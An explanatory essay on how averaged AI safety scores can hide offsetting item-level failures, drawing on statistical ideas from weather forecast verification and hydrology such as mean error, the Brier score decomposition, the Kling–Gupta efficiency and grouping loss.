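# How average safety scores can hide offsetting failures on individual test items

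## What a safety score averages over

A safety evaluation measures how often an AI model does something it should not. An evaluator sends the model a set of prompts, many of them requests for help with something harmful, labels each response as safe or unsafe, and publishes the share that are unsafe. This share is an average over all the prompts, so it can stay the same when the model becomes safer on some prompts and less safe on others.

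Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, gave seven publicly downloadable language models the same 6,000 prompts. Llama 3.1 8B responded harmfully to 1.7% of them and Qwen 2.5 14B to 1.5%, or roughly 100 and 90 prompts. These similar rates don't show whether the two models failed on the same prompts. Only 18 prompts drew a harmful response from all seven models, so at least one other model responded safely to each of about 70 of Qwen's 90. Another 159 prompts drew a harmful response from exactly one model.

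Models that act unsafely about equally often can also differ in what they do the rest of the time. In *Safe, or Simply Incapable?*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested smartphone agents at 684 moments where the next tap could do harm, such as on a subscription page, where the agent should ask before paying. Gemini 3.1 Pro took the unsafe action 10.4% of the time and AutoGLM 9B 9.5%. Gemini took the safe action in 62.0% of cases, but AutoGLM did so in only 19.0%. In the other 71.5%, AutoGLM tapped somewhere irrelevant or issued a command the phone could not use. Tang and colleagues point out that this kind of harmlessness may disappear once the model gets better at using a phone.

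### How a score is made

A safety score depends a good deal on the choice of items, which are individual test cases, usually prompts or tasks. Nearly half the prompts in the set that Mishra and colleagues used were harmless, and leaving those out would almost certainly have raised every model's rate without changing any model. Items can also be flawed. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) reread 160 supposedly harmful prompts from an earlier study. Of the ten about political activities, they found one that would clearly break OpenAI's policy if a model complied, seven that were borderline, and two that were plainly fine, so a model that appropriately helped with those two would be marked as failing both.

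Next the evaluator samples responses. Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a refusal in one response and full instructions in another. A trial is one sampled response to one item. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from a network of nine countries and the European Union, similarly defines a trial as a single attempt at a test item. The item failure probability, $p_i$ for item $i$, is the chance that a single trial on that item fails, with the model, its settings and the grader held fixed.

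The grader is the person or model that labels each response. Mishra and colleagues used a Google model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, and checked its labels against those of two people on the same 1,050 responses. One person marked 161 responses as harmful (15.3%) and the other marked 103 (9.8%). Most graders give only a yes or a no, so working instructions for a weapon add as much to the score as a nasty joke. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* and found that 166 relied mainly or entirely on pass-or-fail proportions, while 36 distinguished degrees of harm.

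Then comes the averaging. Suppose there are $n$ items with $k$ trials each, and let $x_{ij}$ be 1 if trial $j$ on item $i$ fails and 0 if it does not. The aggregate rate is the share of failures over everything:

$$\text{aggregate rate} = \frac{1}{nk}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{k} x_{ij}$$

As the number of trials per item grows, this settles towards the mean of the item failure probabilities, $\bar p = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i p_i$.

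The average $\bar p$ does not determine the individual $p_i$. A failure rate of 1.7% on 6,000 prompts is equally consistent with a model that always fails on 102 of them and never on the rest, and with a model that has a 1.7% chance of failing on each prompt. Mishra and colleagues collected one response per prompt, so a model's own results are not enough to distinguish these two cases.

This also somewhat weakens the comparison of Llama and Qwen. A second run of Llama would probably have failed on a somewhat different set of prompts, so some of the difference between models is due to chance. The models also have more in common than the count of 18 suggests. At least one of the seven failed on 509 prompts. That figure would have been about 1,370 if the models had failed independently, and about 370 if the worst model had failed on every prompt that any other model failed on. Most likely, the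 models share a core of difficult prompts, and some other prompts trouble only one or two models.

How the $p_i$ spread around their mean makes a practical difference. In NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, the US standards agency describes a group of language models that scored about 83% on average on each of two reasoning tasks. On one task, word problems about small tables of data, the models' results were fairly consistent on any given question and varied more from question to question. On the other, judging whether arguments are logically valid, results varied more on the same question and less between questions. These are tests of ability, but the arithmetic carries over to safety. For any pass-or-fail score, the total variance splits exactly in two:

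$$\bar p(1-\bar p) = \underbrace{\frac{1}{n}\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)}_{\text{within items}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{n}\sum_i (p_i-\bar p)^2}_{\text{between items}}$$

The average score fixes the total variance but not how much of it lies between items and how much within them. A developer can find and fix the bad items if most of the variance lies between items, but if most of it lies within items, there is no short list of bad items to fix.

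Evaluators often average again, over categories of harm, and the result depends on how they weight the categories. Suppose one category has ten prompts and five failures, and another has 990 prompts and no failures. The same data give a failure rate of 0.5% if every prompt counts equally and 25% if the two categories count equally. In *AISafetyBenchExplorer*, a catalogue of 195 safety benchmarks, Solanke (2026) found some composite scores that weighted every part equally and others that weighted by domain or by difficulty. Some figures also pool several models. Mishra and colleagues report an overall harmful rate of 3.66% over models whose individual rates range from 1.5% to 6.2%.

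Attack success rates deserve particular suspicion because, as Chouldechova and colleagues show, researchers generally count the share of goals achieved, not the share of attacks that work. A goal is an underlying harmful request that the attacker may try many times. In one published comparison, a new attack method scored 0.89 and its rival 0.31, but the new method had drawn 392 responses for each request and submitted the most promising one to the grader, while the rival got only one response per request.

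### What counts as an error

Errors can be in opposite directions only relative to a chosen reference point. For safety scores, four comparisons are worth distinguishing.

Before releasing a model, a developer can predict how often it will misbehave, then compare that forecast with how often it misbehaves after release. If the forecast was too high for medical questions and too low for legal ones, the errors may cancel out and leave the total correct.

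A safety score can also compare two conditions, usually an old model and a new one on the same items. In OpenAI's tests of jailbreaks for hacking help (prompts written to trick a model out of refusing), GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. This is a large improvement, but if each request drew one response from each model, anywhere from zero to 8.5% of the requests could be ones that Sol refused and Astra fulfilled. Finding the actual share requires comparing the two models' results on each request.

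An evaluator can also compare the model's response with the correct one. A model can fail by fulfilling a request it should have refused (unsafe compliance) or by refusing a harmless one (over-refusal). Anthropic reports these separately for Claude Opus 5, with one rate for harmful requests and another for benign ones. A single accuracy score over both sets could stay the same even if the model gave more unsafe answers, as long as it refused correspondingly fewer harmless requests.

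Finally, a safety score averages over differences between the grader's labels and the true labels. One automatic grader in *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) missed 35 successful attacks and counted 45 attacks as successful that human labellers had rejected, so most of its mistakes offset one another in the final rate.

### Cancellation and dilution

Two quite different things can go wrong in an average, and complaints about averages tend to run them together.

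Suppose a model fails each of four test items with probability 0.10, so the mean failure probability $\bar p$ is 0.10. After the developer updates the model, the probability drops to 0.00 on two items and rises to 0.20 on the other two. The mean is still 0.10, although the model is now twice as likely to fail on half the items. Changes in opposite directions offset each other, which is called cancellation. The average change is zero, but the average size of the changes, ignoring direction, is 0.10.

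An average can also obscure failures through dilution, when a few failures are averaged with many successes. Suppose a model never fails on any of 1,000 items, but after an update it fails every time on five of them and still never on the other 995. With no improvements to offset the new failures, the aggregate failure rate rises from 0% to 0.5%, a change so small that a reader may dismiss it.

Running more trials helps with dilution, because with enough of them a rate of 0.5% is clearly different from zero. It doesn't help with cancellation, because the average would be 0.10 both before and after the update even if an evaluator sampled each of the four items a million times.

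The best-known complaint about averages in AI is mostly about dilution, where good results on many easy cases hide failures on a smaller number of hard ones. *Rethink reporting of evaluation results in AI* (Burnell, Schellaert and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a system that classified photographs of faces as male or female with 90% accuracy. It misclassified 34.5% of darker-skinned women, compared with 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. These errors don't offset one another, because every wrong label lowers the accuracy.

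But the same data show cancellation when each group's error rate is compared with the average. If a buyer uses the overall error rate of 10% as a forecast for everybody, it is 24.5 points too low for darker-skinned women and 9.2 points too high for lighter-skinned men. Across all the faces in the test, the forecast's errors sum to zero, because deviations from a mean always do. So whether a dataset contains cancellation depends on what the results are compared with.

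Dilution is easy to find in safety testing. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) describes a test with three responses to each prompt. On average, about 14.4% of responses failed, but the failures were concentrated in a small part of the test, and most prompts had none. The models all looked broadly safe and similar in their category scores.

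Cancellation takes more work to spot because the evaluator needs estimates for each item under both conditions. Chouldechova and colleagues obtained such estimates by sampling responses from two Llama 2 models to 100 harmful prompts, under 49 settings for how the models pick their words. The average chance that a single response would comply stayed at about 0.2 across nearly all of these settings. But as they increased the randomness, many prompts became less likely to get a compliant response, while the chance for others rose from practically zero to a little above it. A reader who saw only the average would have concluded that the setting made no difference.

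### Benchmarks and red-team exercises

All of this depends on which items are in the test, and evaluators choose items in two very different ways.

A benchmark gives every model the same fixed set of items. The average score can estimate how well a model does on those exact items or how well it would do on the wider population of similar items, a distinction NIST makes. The second estimate is less certain because a different draw of items would have given a different average. That wider population may also be narrow. Yu and colleagues count 81% of safety benchmarks as testing only for risks that their makers had defined in advance.

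In a red-team exercise, people or programs search for prompts that break the model and keep the ones that work, so the success rate depends on the attackers' skill and patience as well as on the model. Some exercises are meant only to show that a failure can happen, and one bad response is enough for that. Chouldechova and colleagues compare these to an existence proof. NAAIMES leaves red-team testing out of its guidance on automated evaluation for now. Neither a benchmark nor a red-team exercise gives the rate at which ordinary users will meet unsafe responses, unless someone has matched the items to ordinary use.

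In practice developers mix the two. OpenAI, for example, tested GPT-6 Astra on challenging requests drawn partly from real use and partly from human red-teaming. But if a developer collects only requests on which the old model failed, the new model cannot do worse on any of them. Its average can then look excellent even if it fulfils other requests that the old model refused, because the test includes none of those.

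## How errors in opposite directions cancel

Suppose a developer forecasts that a new model will fail on 10% of harmful prompts, whatever the prompts are about. Testers then try four equally large families of prompts, and the true failure rates are 2% for fraud, 18% for hacking, 0% for weapons and 20% for drugs. These rates average 10%, so the forecast was exactly right for the aggregate, but it was off by at least 8 percentage points for every family.

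Weather forecasters often face this problem and track it with three statistics. Each is calculated from the signed error $e_i = f_i - o_i$, the forecast for family $i$ minus the outcome, so a positive error means the forecast was too high.

$$\text{mean error} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i e_i \qquad \text{mean absolute error} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i |e_i| \qquad \text{root mean squared error} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_i e_i^2}$$

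The mean error, or bias, keeps the signs, so errors in opposite directions offset each other. The mean absolute error drops the signs before averaging. Squaring also removes the signs but gives large errors extra weight, and the square root at the end brings the result back to percentage points. (When the forecasts are probabilities and the outcomes are yes or no, meteorologists call the mean squared error the Brier score.)

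| Prompt family | Forecast | True rate | Signed error | Absolute error | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 10 | 2 | +8 | 8 | 64 |
| Hacking | 10 | 18 | −8 | 8 | 64 |
| Weapons | 10 | 0 | +10 | 10 | 100 |
| Drugs | 10 | 20 | −10 | 10 | 100 |
| Average | 10 | 10 | 0 | 9 | 82 |

The root mean squared error is the square root of 82, about 9.1 points.

### What a mean error of zero leaves open

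The mean squared error always equals the square of the mean error plus the variance of the errors. To see this, write $\bar e$ for the mean error, split each error into $\bar e + (e_i - \bar e)$, then square and average:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i e_i^2 = \bar e^2 + 2\bar e\cdot\frac{1}{n}\sum_i (e_i-\bar e) + \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (e_i-\bar e)^2$$

$$\phantom{\frac{1}{n}\sum_i e_i^2} = \bar e^2 + \text{variance of the errors}$$

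The middle term disappears because deviations from a mean sum to zero. In the example, the mean error is zero, so all 82 squared points are variance.

A reader can't infer anything about the variance of the errors from a mean error of zero. The individual errors are limited only by the fact that a failure rate must be between 0% and 100%. A forecast of 10% for every item could be 90 points too low on a tenth of the items and 10 points too high on the rest, and its mean error would still be zero.

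The mean error can be zero even when a forecaster predicts the right set of rates but assigns them to the wrong families. Suppose the developer had forecast 18% for fraud, 2% for hacking, 20% for weapons and 0% for drugs. The mean error would still be zero, but the mean absolute error would double to 18 points. Stanski, Wilson and Burrows (1989) give a similar example about temperature in *Survey of Common Verification Methods in Meteorology*, a manual for Canada's weather service. In the chapter *Common Verification Methods*, they point out that a forecaster could swap the winter and summer forecasts without changing the bias for the year. They also give two sets of ten daily forecasts, both 0.8 °C too warm on average. The typical miss is 2.8 °C in one set and 6.4 °C in the other.

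How much of the error cancels is easy to work out. Add up the positive errors and divide by $n$ to get $P$, then do the same with the sizes of the negative errors to get $N$. The mean error is $P - N$ and the mean absolute error is $P + N$. So the mean error, ignoring its sign, can never exceed the mean absolute error, and the gap between them is

$$\text{mean absolute error} - |\text{mean error}| = 2\min(P, N)$$

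This gap measures how much the errors cancel. It is zero if all the errors have the same sign, and it equals the mean absolute error if they cancel completely. In the four-family example, $P$ and $N$ are both 4.5 points, so the gap is 9 points.

In real forecasts, most of the error can cancel out in the average. Ghelli (2013), in *What do verification scores tell us?*, a talk from Europe's main centre for medium-range forecasting, maps 8,384 temperature forecasts over Africa and its surroundings. The forecasts were too cold by 0.26 °C on average, but their mean absolute error was 1.69 °C, so about 85% of the mean absolute error cancelled out.

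### Pooling and stratifying

*Forecast verification*, an online guide by meteorologists, warns that the mean error can give "a perfect score for a bad forecast if there are compensating errors". Stanski and colleagues want nobody to present a bias on its own. They also complain that summary scores had been oversold, and that people had tried to give managers a single number for the quality of all the service's forecasts.

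Instead of pooling all cases into one score, evaluators can stratify them, which means dividing them into groups and scoring each group separately. Pooling makes a statistic steadier because it uses more cases. But *Forecast verification* explains that a pooled score can hide differences between unlike cases and is weighted towards the most common conditions, such as days without severe weather. In Canada, yes-or-no forecasts of rain and snow were usually more accurate in winter than in summer, when precipitation varies over small distances, so a single score for the year would describe neither season well.

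Season is a grouping unrelated to the forecast itself, and prompt families are the same sort of grouping. An evaluator can also group cases by what the forecaster predicted or by what happened, and Stanski and colleagues recommend doing both. Their example is a set of 701 temperature forecasts for Canada's Atlantic region that missed several days of extreme cold. Lowering every forecast by 10 °C would have caught all but one of those days but also caused many false alarms. Someone who looked only at the days that turned out extremely cold would see the improvement and none of the false alarms. Likewise, a safety test with only harmful prompts would give a perfect score to a model that refused everything.

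Grouping by forecast would not reveal the errors in the four-family example. The developer forecast 10% for all four families, so they would form a single group with a mean error of zero. To find the errors, an evaluator has to divide the prompts by a factor that the forecast left out.

Dividing the trials into small groups can make errors appear to cancel even when the forecast is perfect. Suppose each of four families really fails 10% of the time, as forecast, and the evaluator runs 50 trials on each. By chance, the measured rates would differ from the forecast by about 3.3 points on average, some high and some low. The average over all 200 trials would typically differ by only about 1.7 points, because some of these chance errors offset each other. The gap between the two figures, about 1.6 points, comes entirely from chance. A measured gap of 1 or 2 points would therefore be expected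 from chance alone in this example, but a gap of 9 points would be hard to explain that way.

### Two wrong floods that beat one

The damage is greater when people tune a model to raise its score, because they can end up choosing errors that cancel. Hydrologists, who tune models that estimate river flow from rainfall, have studied this problem closely.

A standard score in hydrology, the Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency, is 1 minus the mean squared error divided by the variance of the observed flow. A perfect simulation scores 1, and one no better than predicting the observed mean every day scores 0. The four-family forecast would score exactly 0, since 10% is the observed mean. In *Decomposition of the mean squared error and NSE performance criteria*, Gupta, Kling and colleagues (2009) found that tuning for this score tends to produce simulations that vary too little. They also found that on rivers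 with very variable flow, the score gives little weight to errors in the total volume of water.

They traced both faults by splitting the mean squared error further. Let $\mu_s$ and $\mu_o$ be the means of the simulated and observed flow, $\sigma_s$ and $\sigma_o$ their standard deviations, and $r$ the correlation between them. Then

$$\text{mean squared error} = 2\sigma_s\sigma_o(1-r) + (\sigma_s-\sigma_o)^2 + (\mu_s-\mu_o)^2$$

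The last term is the squared mean error from before, and the other two add up to the variance of the errors. Gupta and colleagues then built a new score, the Kling–Gupta efficiency, which gives timing, variability and volume a term each:

$$\text{KGE} = 1 - \sqrt{(r-1)^2 + (\alpha-1)^2 + (\beta-1)^2}, \qquad \alpha = \frac{\sigma_s}{\sigma_o}, \quad \beta = \frac{\mu_s}{\mu_o}$$

This was a sensible response to the faults they had found, but it allowed errors to cancel again. Cinkus, Mazzilli and colleagues (2023) demonstrated this in *When best is the enemy of good*, using an artificial river record with two floods of identical shape. They simulated each flood by multiplying the true flow by a factor, where 1 is perfect, 0.75 is a quarter too low and 1.2 is a fifth too high. They tried every pairing of 361 factors between about 0.44 and 2.29, spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale, and scored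 the resulting 130,321 simulations with nine criteria.

Two of these simulations make the point. Both get the first flood wrong by a factor of 0.75. One of them then gets the second flood exactly right, while the other overshoots it by a factor of 1.2. Nobody could reasonably prefer the simulation with two errors, since it is equally bad on one flood and worse on the other. These are the published components, with the Kling–Gupta efficiency worked out from them:

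| | Both floods wrong (0.75 and 1.2) | One flood wrong (0.75 and 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Volume ratio $\beta$ | 0.98 | 0.88 |
| Variability ratio $\alpha$ | 1.01 | 0.89 |
| Correlation $r$ | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Kling–Gupta efficiency | about 0.95 | about 0.84 |

The simulation with two errors also scored higher than the other under all six variants of the Kling–Gupta efficiency that Cinkus and colleagues tried. Only the Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency and the modified index of agreement, which uses absolute errors, ranked the two simulations correctly.

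Whenever the first flood was wrong, the simulation that scored highest on the Kling–Gupta efficiency or any of its variants also had the second flood wrong, always in the opposite direction. On the other two criteria, the highest-scoring simulation always had the second flood exactly right. Many simulations that had both floods wrong scored a perfect 1 on one variant, the Liu mean efficiency.

### Why the formula works this way

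Errors in opposite directions cancel because the volume ratio $\beta$ adds up all the water before comparing the totals. If two identical floods are scaled by factors $\omega_1$ and $\omega_2$, the ratio equals $(\omega_1+\omega_2)/2$. If the first factor stays at 0.75, raising the second from 1 to 1.25 brings the ratio to its ideal value of 1. The volume term therefore improves even as the error on the second flood grows to a 25% overshoot.

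Squared error is calculated for each flood separately and then summed. For the same two floods, the sum is proportional to $(\omega_1-1)^2 + (\omega_2-1)^2$, and the second flood's contribution is smallest at $\omega_2 = 1$, regardless of the error in the first. By this measure, the simulation with two errors is 64% worse.

The correlation term in the Kling–Gupta efficiency does reflect the extra error, dropping from 0.99 to 0.96, but the improvement in the other two terms, which both compare summaries of the whole record, outweighs this small loss. Any composite safety score would have the same weakness if it gave credit for getting a total right. For example, if one term measured how closely a model's overall refusal rate matched a target, a model that wrongly fulfilled some requests could raise its score by wrongly refusing others.

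Cinkus and colleagues also used real data from the Unica springs in Slovenia. They compared a neural network with a bucket model, which represents the ground as a few connected water stores, over one year of flow. The bucket model badly overestimated several floods and missed some small ones, but its total volume was almost exactly right, while the network's was 8% too low. The bucket model's total absolute error over the year was about 16% larger than the network's. Its Kling–Gupta efficiency, calculated from the published components, is nevertheless higher, at about 0.87 against 0.76 for the network. The Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency ranks the network higher, at about 0.87 against 0.81 for the bucket model.

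This case is less convincing than the artificial floods. Cinkus and colleagues deliberately picked a bucket simulation with a lot of cancellation, and they concede that their preference for the network rests partly on expert judgement. The network's flow also varied 22% too little, which accounts for most of its lost points and is a flaw that Gupta and colleagues designed their score to catch. So the Unica comparison shows that cancellation can help a worse model in practice, but not that cancellation was the main reason for the ranking.

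Cinkus and colleagues recommend criteria that are less prone to cancellation, namely the modified index of agreement, which showed none, and three of the milder Kling–Gupta variants. Another option is to reweight the terms, which Gupta and colleagues allowed for in their original proposal but hardly anyone does. On the Unica data, the network scored higher than the bucket model once the correlation term had four times the weight of the others. But adjusting the weights until the score agrees with the experts is a little uncomfortable, because the score then adds nothing to their judgment.

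Going back to the Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency doesn't fully solve the problem either. *The divide and measure nonconformity* (Klotz, Gauch and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that scores 0.77 on one stretch of a river record and 0.75 on a later flood, but 0.80 on the two together. Adding the flood makes the observed mean a poorer guess for the whole record, so the model looks better by comparison. By contrast, a plain average, such as a pooled failure rate or mean squared error, always lies between the values for the parts.

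It is probably better not to combine the terms. *Mean squared error, deconstructed* argues that composite scores are inherently subjective, and splits the squared error of three river-flow models at 1,021 gauges into parts with clear meanings, such as season or variability. A reader who saw the Unica components side by side would learn that one model had the right total and the other had better timing, which is more useful than knowing which scored 0.87.

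### What absolute and squared errors leave out

Absolute and squared errors don't cancel, but they lose the direction of the error. If the four true rates had been 18%, 18%, 20% and 20%, the forecast of 10% would have been too low for every family. The mean absolute error would still be 9 points and the root mean squared error still 9.1. For a developer deciding whether to release a model, this is a much worse mistake than the original one, and only the mean error, now −9, gives it away. (An error in points also conceals proportions: 10% is five times the true rate for fraud but only about half the rate for hacking.)

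The mean error, the mean absolute error and the root mean squared error together still don't show where the errors are. If the rates for weapons and drugs were swapped, so that the model failed on 20% of weapons prompts and never on drugs, all three statistics would stay the same, though most people would feel quite differently about releasing the model.

Nor does any one of them separate many small errors from a few large ones. Imagine a test of 10,000 items on which the forecast is off by 1 point everywhere, and another on which it is off by 100 points on one item and perfect on the rest. The root mean squared error is 1 point in both cases. The mean absolute error is 1 point in the first case and 0.01 in the second, so the two statistics together do tell the cases apart. *Mean absolute error and root mean square error* (2017) gives the exact relation:

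$$\text{mean squared error} = (\text{mean absolute error})^2 + \text{variance of the absolute errors}$$

For the four families, the mean squared error is 82, which is the square of the mean absolute error (81) plus the variance of the absolute errors (1). The variance is small because all the errors are about the same size. If the true rates had been 0%, 2%, 10% and 28%, the mean error would still be 0 and the mean absolute error still 9, but the variance would be 41. The mean squared error would then be 122, and the root mean squared error would rise to 11.0 points.

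Geoscientists have argued for years about whether to report the mean absolute error or the root mean squared error. Willmott and Matsuura (2005), in *Advantages of the mean absolute error (MAE)*, object that the root mean squared error mixes the average size of the errors with their spread. Chai and Draxler (2014), in *Root mean square error (RMSE) or mean absolute error (MAE)?*, defend the root mean squared error for errors that follow a bell curve, and say that assessing a model often requires several measures. Hodson (2022) argues in *Root-mean-square error (RMSE) or mean absolute error (MAE)* that the right choice depends on how the errors are distributed, and that reporting both can confuse readers.

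Hodson's advice seems right for choosing the most accurate model, which is its main purpose. Someone looking for hidden failures can instead compare the root mean squared error with the mean absolute error. The mixing that Willmott and Matsuura dislike makes this comparison informative, since a much higher root mean squared error means that a few items are badly wrong. Identifying those items requires the item-level results.

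## Calibration, resolution and what they miss about single items

The four-family example compared forecasts with true failure rates, but an evaluator sees only whether each response passes or fails. Weather forecasters have the same difficulty. If they announce a 30% chance of rain, the day is either wet or dry, and neither result proves them wrong.

Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, wanted a score that forecasters could not improve by "playing the system", which meant announcing something other than what they believed. Let $f_t$ be the forecast probability for trial $t$, and let $x_t$ be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The Brier score is the mean squared error, so lower is better:

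$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_t (f_t - x_t)^2$$

(Brier's original version also counted the error in the probability of no rain, which doubles every figure. The figures here use the modern, halved scale.)

To see why honesty pays, suppose an item fails with probability $p$ and the forecaster announces $f$. The squared error is $(1-f)^2$ if the trial fails and $f^2$ if it passes, so on average it is

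$$p(1-f)^2 + (1-p)f^2 = (f-p)^2 + p(1-p)$$

The first part is zero only if the forecaster gives the true probability, and the second part doesn't depend on the forecast. For an item that fails 10% of the time, a forecast of 10% scores 0.09 on average, a forecast of 0% scores 0.10, and a forecast of 50% scores 0.25.

Forecasts can be useful even when the stated probabilities are wrong. Brier tabulated 85 forecasts of rain by members of the US Weather Bureau. It rained after only 7% of the forecasts below 20%, and after half of the forecasts of 80% or more. The forecasters could tell wetter days from drier ones, but their high probabilities were much too high. Brier also warned that a good match between forecast and observed frequencies is not enough to show that forecasts are useful.

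### Murphy's decomposition

In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy split the Brier score into parts that separate calibration from resolution. His method groups trials that have the same forecast. Group $k$ has $n_k$ trials, a forecast $f_k$ and an observed failure frequency $o_k$. The failure frequency over all trials is $\bar o$.

Within a group, the errors have a mean of $f_k - o_k$ and a variance of $o_k(1-o_k)$. Since the mean squared error equals the squared mean error plus the variance of the errors,

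$$\text{Brier score} = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}(f_k-o_k)^2 + \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\,o_k(1-o_k)$$

The last sum is the variance of the outcomes within groups. It equals their total variance, $\bar o(1-\bar o)$, minus the variance between groups. Substituting this gives Murphy's result:

$$\text{Brier score} = \underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}(f_k-o_k)^2}_{\text{calibration}} - \underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}(o_k-\bar o)^2}_{\text{resolution}} + \underbrace{\bar o(1-\bar o)}_{\text{uncertainty}}$$

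The calibration term is the average squared gap between the forecasts and the frequencies that followed them, so it is zero for a perfectly calibrated forecaster. Resolution is larger when those frequencies differ widely from one forecast to another, and it lowers the score. Uncertainty depends only on the outcomes and is highest when half the trials fail.

Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, gives a more intuitive way to calculate the same terms. Replace every forecast with the frequency that actually followed it. The improvement in the Brier score is the calibration term, and the remaining advantage over always forecasting $\bar o$ is the resolution. Siegert tried this on 27 yearly forecasts of whether Europe's summer would be warmer than the one before. The forecasts scored 0.139, the corrected ones 0.116, and a constant forecast of 59% scored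 0.241. So calibration was about 0.02 and resolution 0.125. (With only 27 years, and a correction fitted to those same years, both figures are rough.)

In the four-family example, with equally many trials per family and no sampling noise, three possible forecasts would score as follows:

| Forecast for fraud, hacking, weapons, drugs | Calibration | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
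| 10%, 10%, 10%, 10% | 0 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 2%, 18%, 0%, 20% (the true rates) | 0 | 0.0082 | 0.09 | 0.0818 |
| 18%, 2%, 20%, 0% | 0.0328 | 0.0082 | 0.09 | 0.1146 |

The forecast with the rates swapped has just as much resolution as the correct one, because both give each family its own number. *Forecast verification* explains that forecasts can have resolution even if they are wrong, provided they separate one type of outcome from another. Only the calibration term penalises the swap.

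The table also shows that good information improves the Brier score very little when failures are uncommon. A developer who knew every family's exact rate would improve the score by only 0.0082, or about 9%, over one who assumed the same rate for every family. Yet only the first developer would know that one in five drugs prompts gets through.

### A safety score as a forecast for every item

Evaluators don't usually intend an aggregate rate as a forecast for each prompt, but readers may well use it that way. Someone who knows only that a model fails 10% of the time will expect about a 10% chance of failure on any prompt.

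Taken literally, this is a forecast of $\bar p$ for every item. All the trials then fall into one group, whose observed frequency is also $\bar p$, apart from sampling noise. The calibration and resolution terms are both zero, so the Brier score is $\bar p(1-\bar p)$. Brier had already pointed out that anyone who has to give the same forecast every time scores best by forecasting the overall frequency.

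An aggregate rate is a perfectly calibrated forecast even when it misdescribes individual items. Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, describe the equivalent problem in lending. A bank could predict that everyone in a poor community has the community's average chance of repaying a loan. Its predictions would be perfectly calibrated for the community, but it would turn down people who were well able to repay.

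The formula for a single item shows how much the average leaves out. Setting $f$ to $\bar p$ and averaging over all items splits $\bar p(1-\bar p)$ into the two parts described earlier, the variance of $p_i$ between items and the mean of $p_i(1-p_i)$ within them. A forecaster who knew every $p_i$ would score only the mean of $p_i(1-p_i)$, so the variance of $p_i$ is what a reader loses by having only the average. Here are three sets of items with an aggregate rate of 10%:

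| Items | Variance of $p_i$ | Mean of $p_i(1-p_i)$ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every item fails one time in ten | 0 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Half never fail, half fail one time in five | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| A tenth always fail, the rest never do | 0.09 | 0 | 0.09 |

An average failure rate of 10% is the best possible forecast for each item if every item fails one time in ten. If instead a tenth of the items always fail and the rest never do, the average is wrong for every item, and a list of the bad ones would predict every trial perfectly. Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2022) point out in *Beyond calibration* that Brier scores are ambiguous in the same way. A score of 0.15 could come from a classifier whose probabilities are as good as they can be, or from a poor one on a task where near-perfect prediction is possible.

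### Errors that cancel inside a bin

A developer could do better by giving each prompt its own predicted failure probability. Such predictions rarely repeat exactly, so evaluators sort them into bins, such as 0 to 0.2 and 0.2 to 0.4. The most popular summary is the expected calibration error. For each bin $b$, it takes the gap between the average forecast $\bar f_b$ and the observed frequency $o_b$, ignores the sign, and weights the gap by the number of trials:

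$$\text{expected calibration error} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,|\bar f_b - o_b|$$

Errors lose their signs only after they are averaged within each bin, so they can offset each other within a bin but not across bins.

Suppose a bin contains only forecasts of a 10% chance of failure. Half its items never fail and half fail 20% of the time. The observed failure rate is 10%, so the calibration gap is zero, although the forecast is off by 10 percentage points for every item.

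Or suppose half the items in the bin have a forecast of 0.05 and fail 15% of the time, while the other half have a forecast of 0.15 and fail 5% of the time. The average forecast and the observed frequency are again both 0.1, so the gap is zero. This forecaster is worse, because the items it rates as safer fail more often.

Narrower bins would expose the second forecaster, at the price of fewer trials per bin and noisier frequencies. Stephenson, Coelho and Jolliffe (2008), in *Two Extra Components in the Brier Score Decomposition*, found another repair. They showed that Murphy's three terms no longer add up to the Brier score when a bin contains different forecasts, and worked out what is missing:

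$$\text{Brier score} = \text{calibration} - \text{resolution} + \text{uncertainty} + V - C$$

Here $V$ is the variance of the forecasts within bins, and $C$ is twice the covariance between forecasts and outcomes within bins. If the backwards forecaster's whole test is in one bin, $V$ is 0.0025 and $C$ is −0.005. $C$ is negative because the forecasts tend to be lower for items where the event happens. The Brier score is therefore 0.0975, worse than the 0.09 for forecasting 10% every time.

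These terms can be large. Stephenson and colleagues examined 4,928 forecasts of whether the surface of the tropical Pacific would be warmer than normal. The true Brier score was 0.19, but with only a few bins, the three traditional terms added up to as much as 25% more than that.

Both extra terms are zero when every forecast in a bin is the same, so they don't help in the bin where every forecast is 0.1 or when an aggregate rate is used as the forecast for every item.

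### Grouping loss

What remains is the spread of true probabilities among items that got the same forecast. Kull and Flach (2015), in *Novel Decompositions of Proper Scoring Rules for Classification*, call the resulting error the grouping loss. Let $c_i$ be the average failure probability of all the items with the same forecast as item $i$. The expected Brier score is then

$$\underbrace{\frac{1}{n}\sum_i (f_i-c_i)^2}_{\text{calibration}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{n}\sum_i (c_i-p_i)^2}_{\text{grouping loss}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{n}\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)}_{\text{irreducible}}$$

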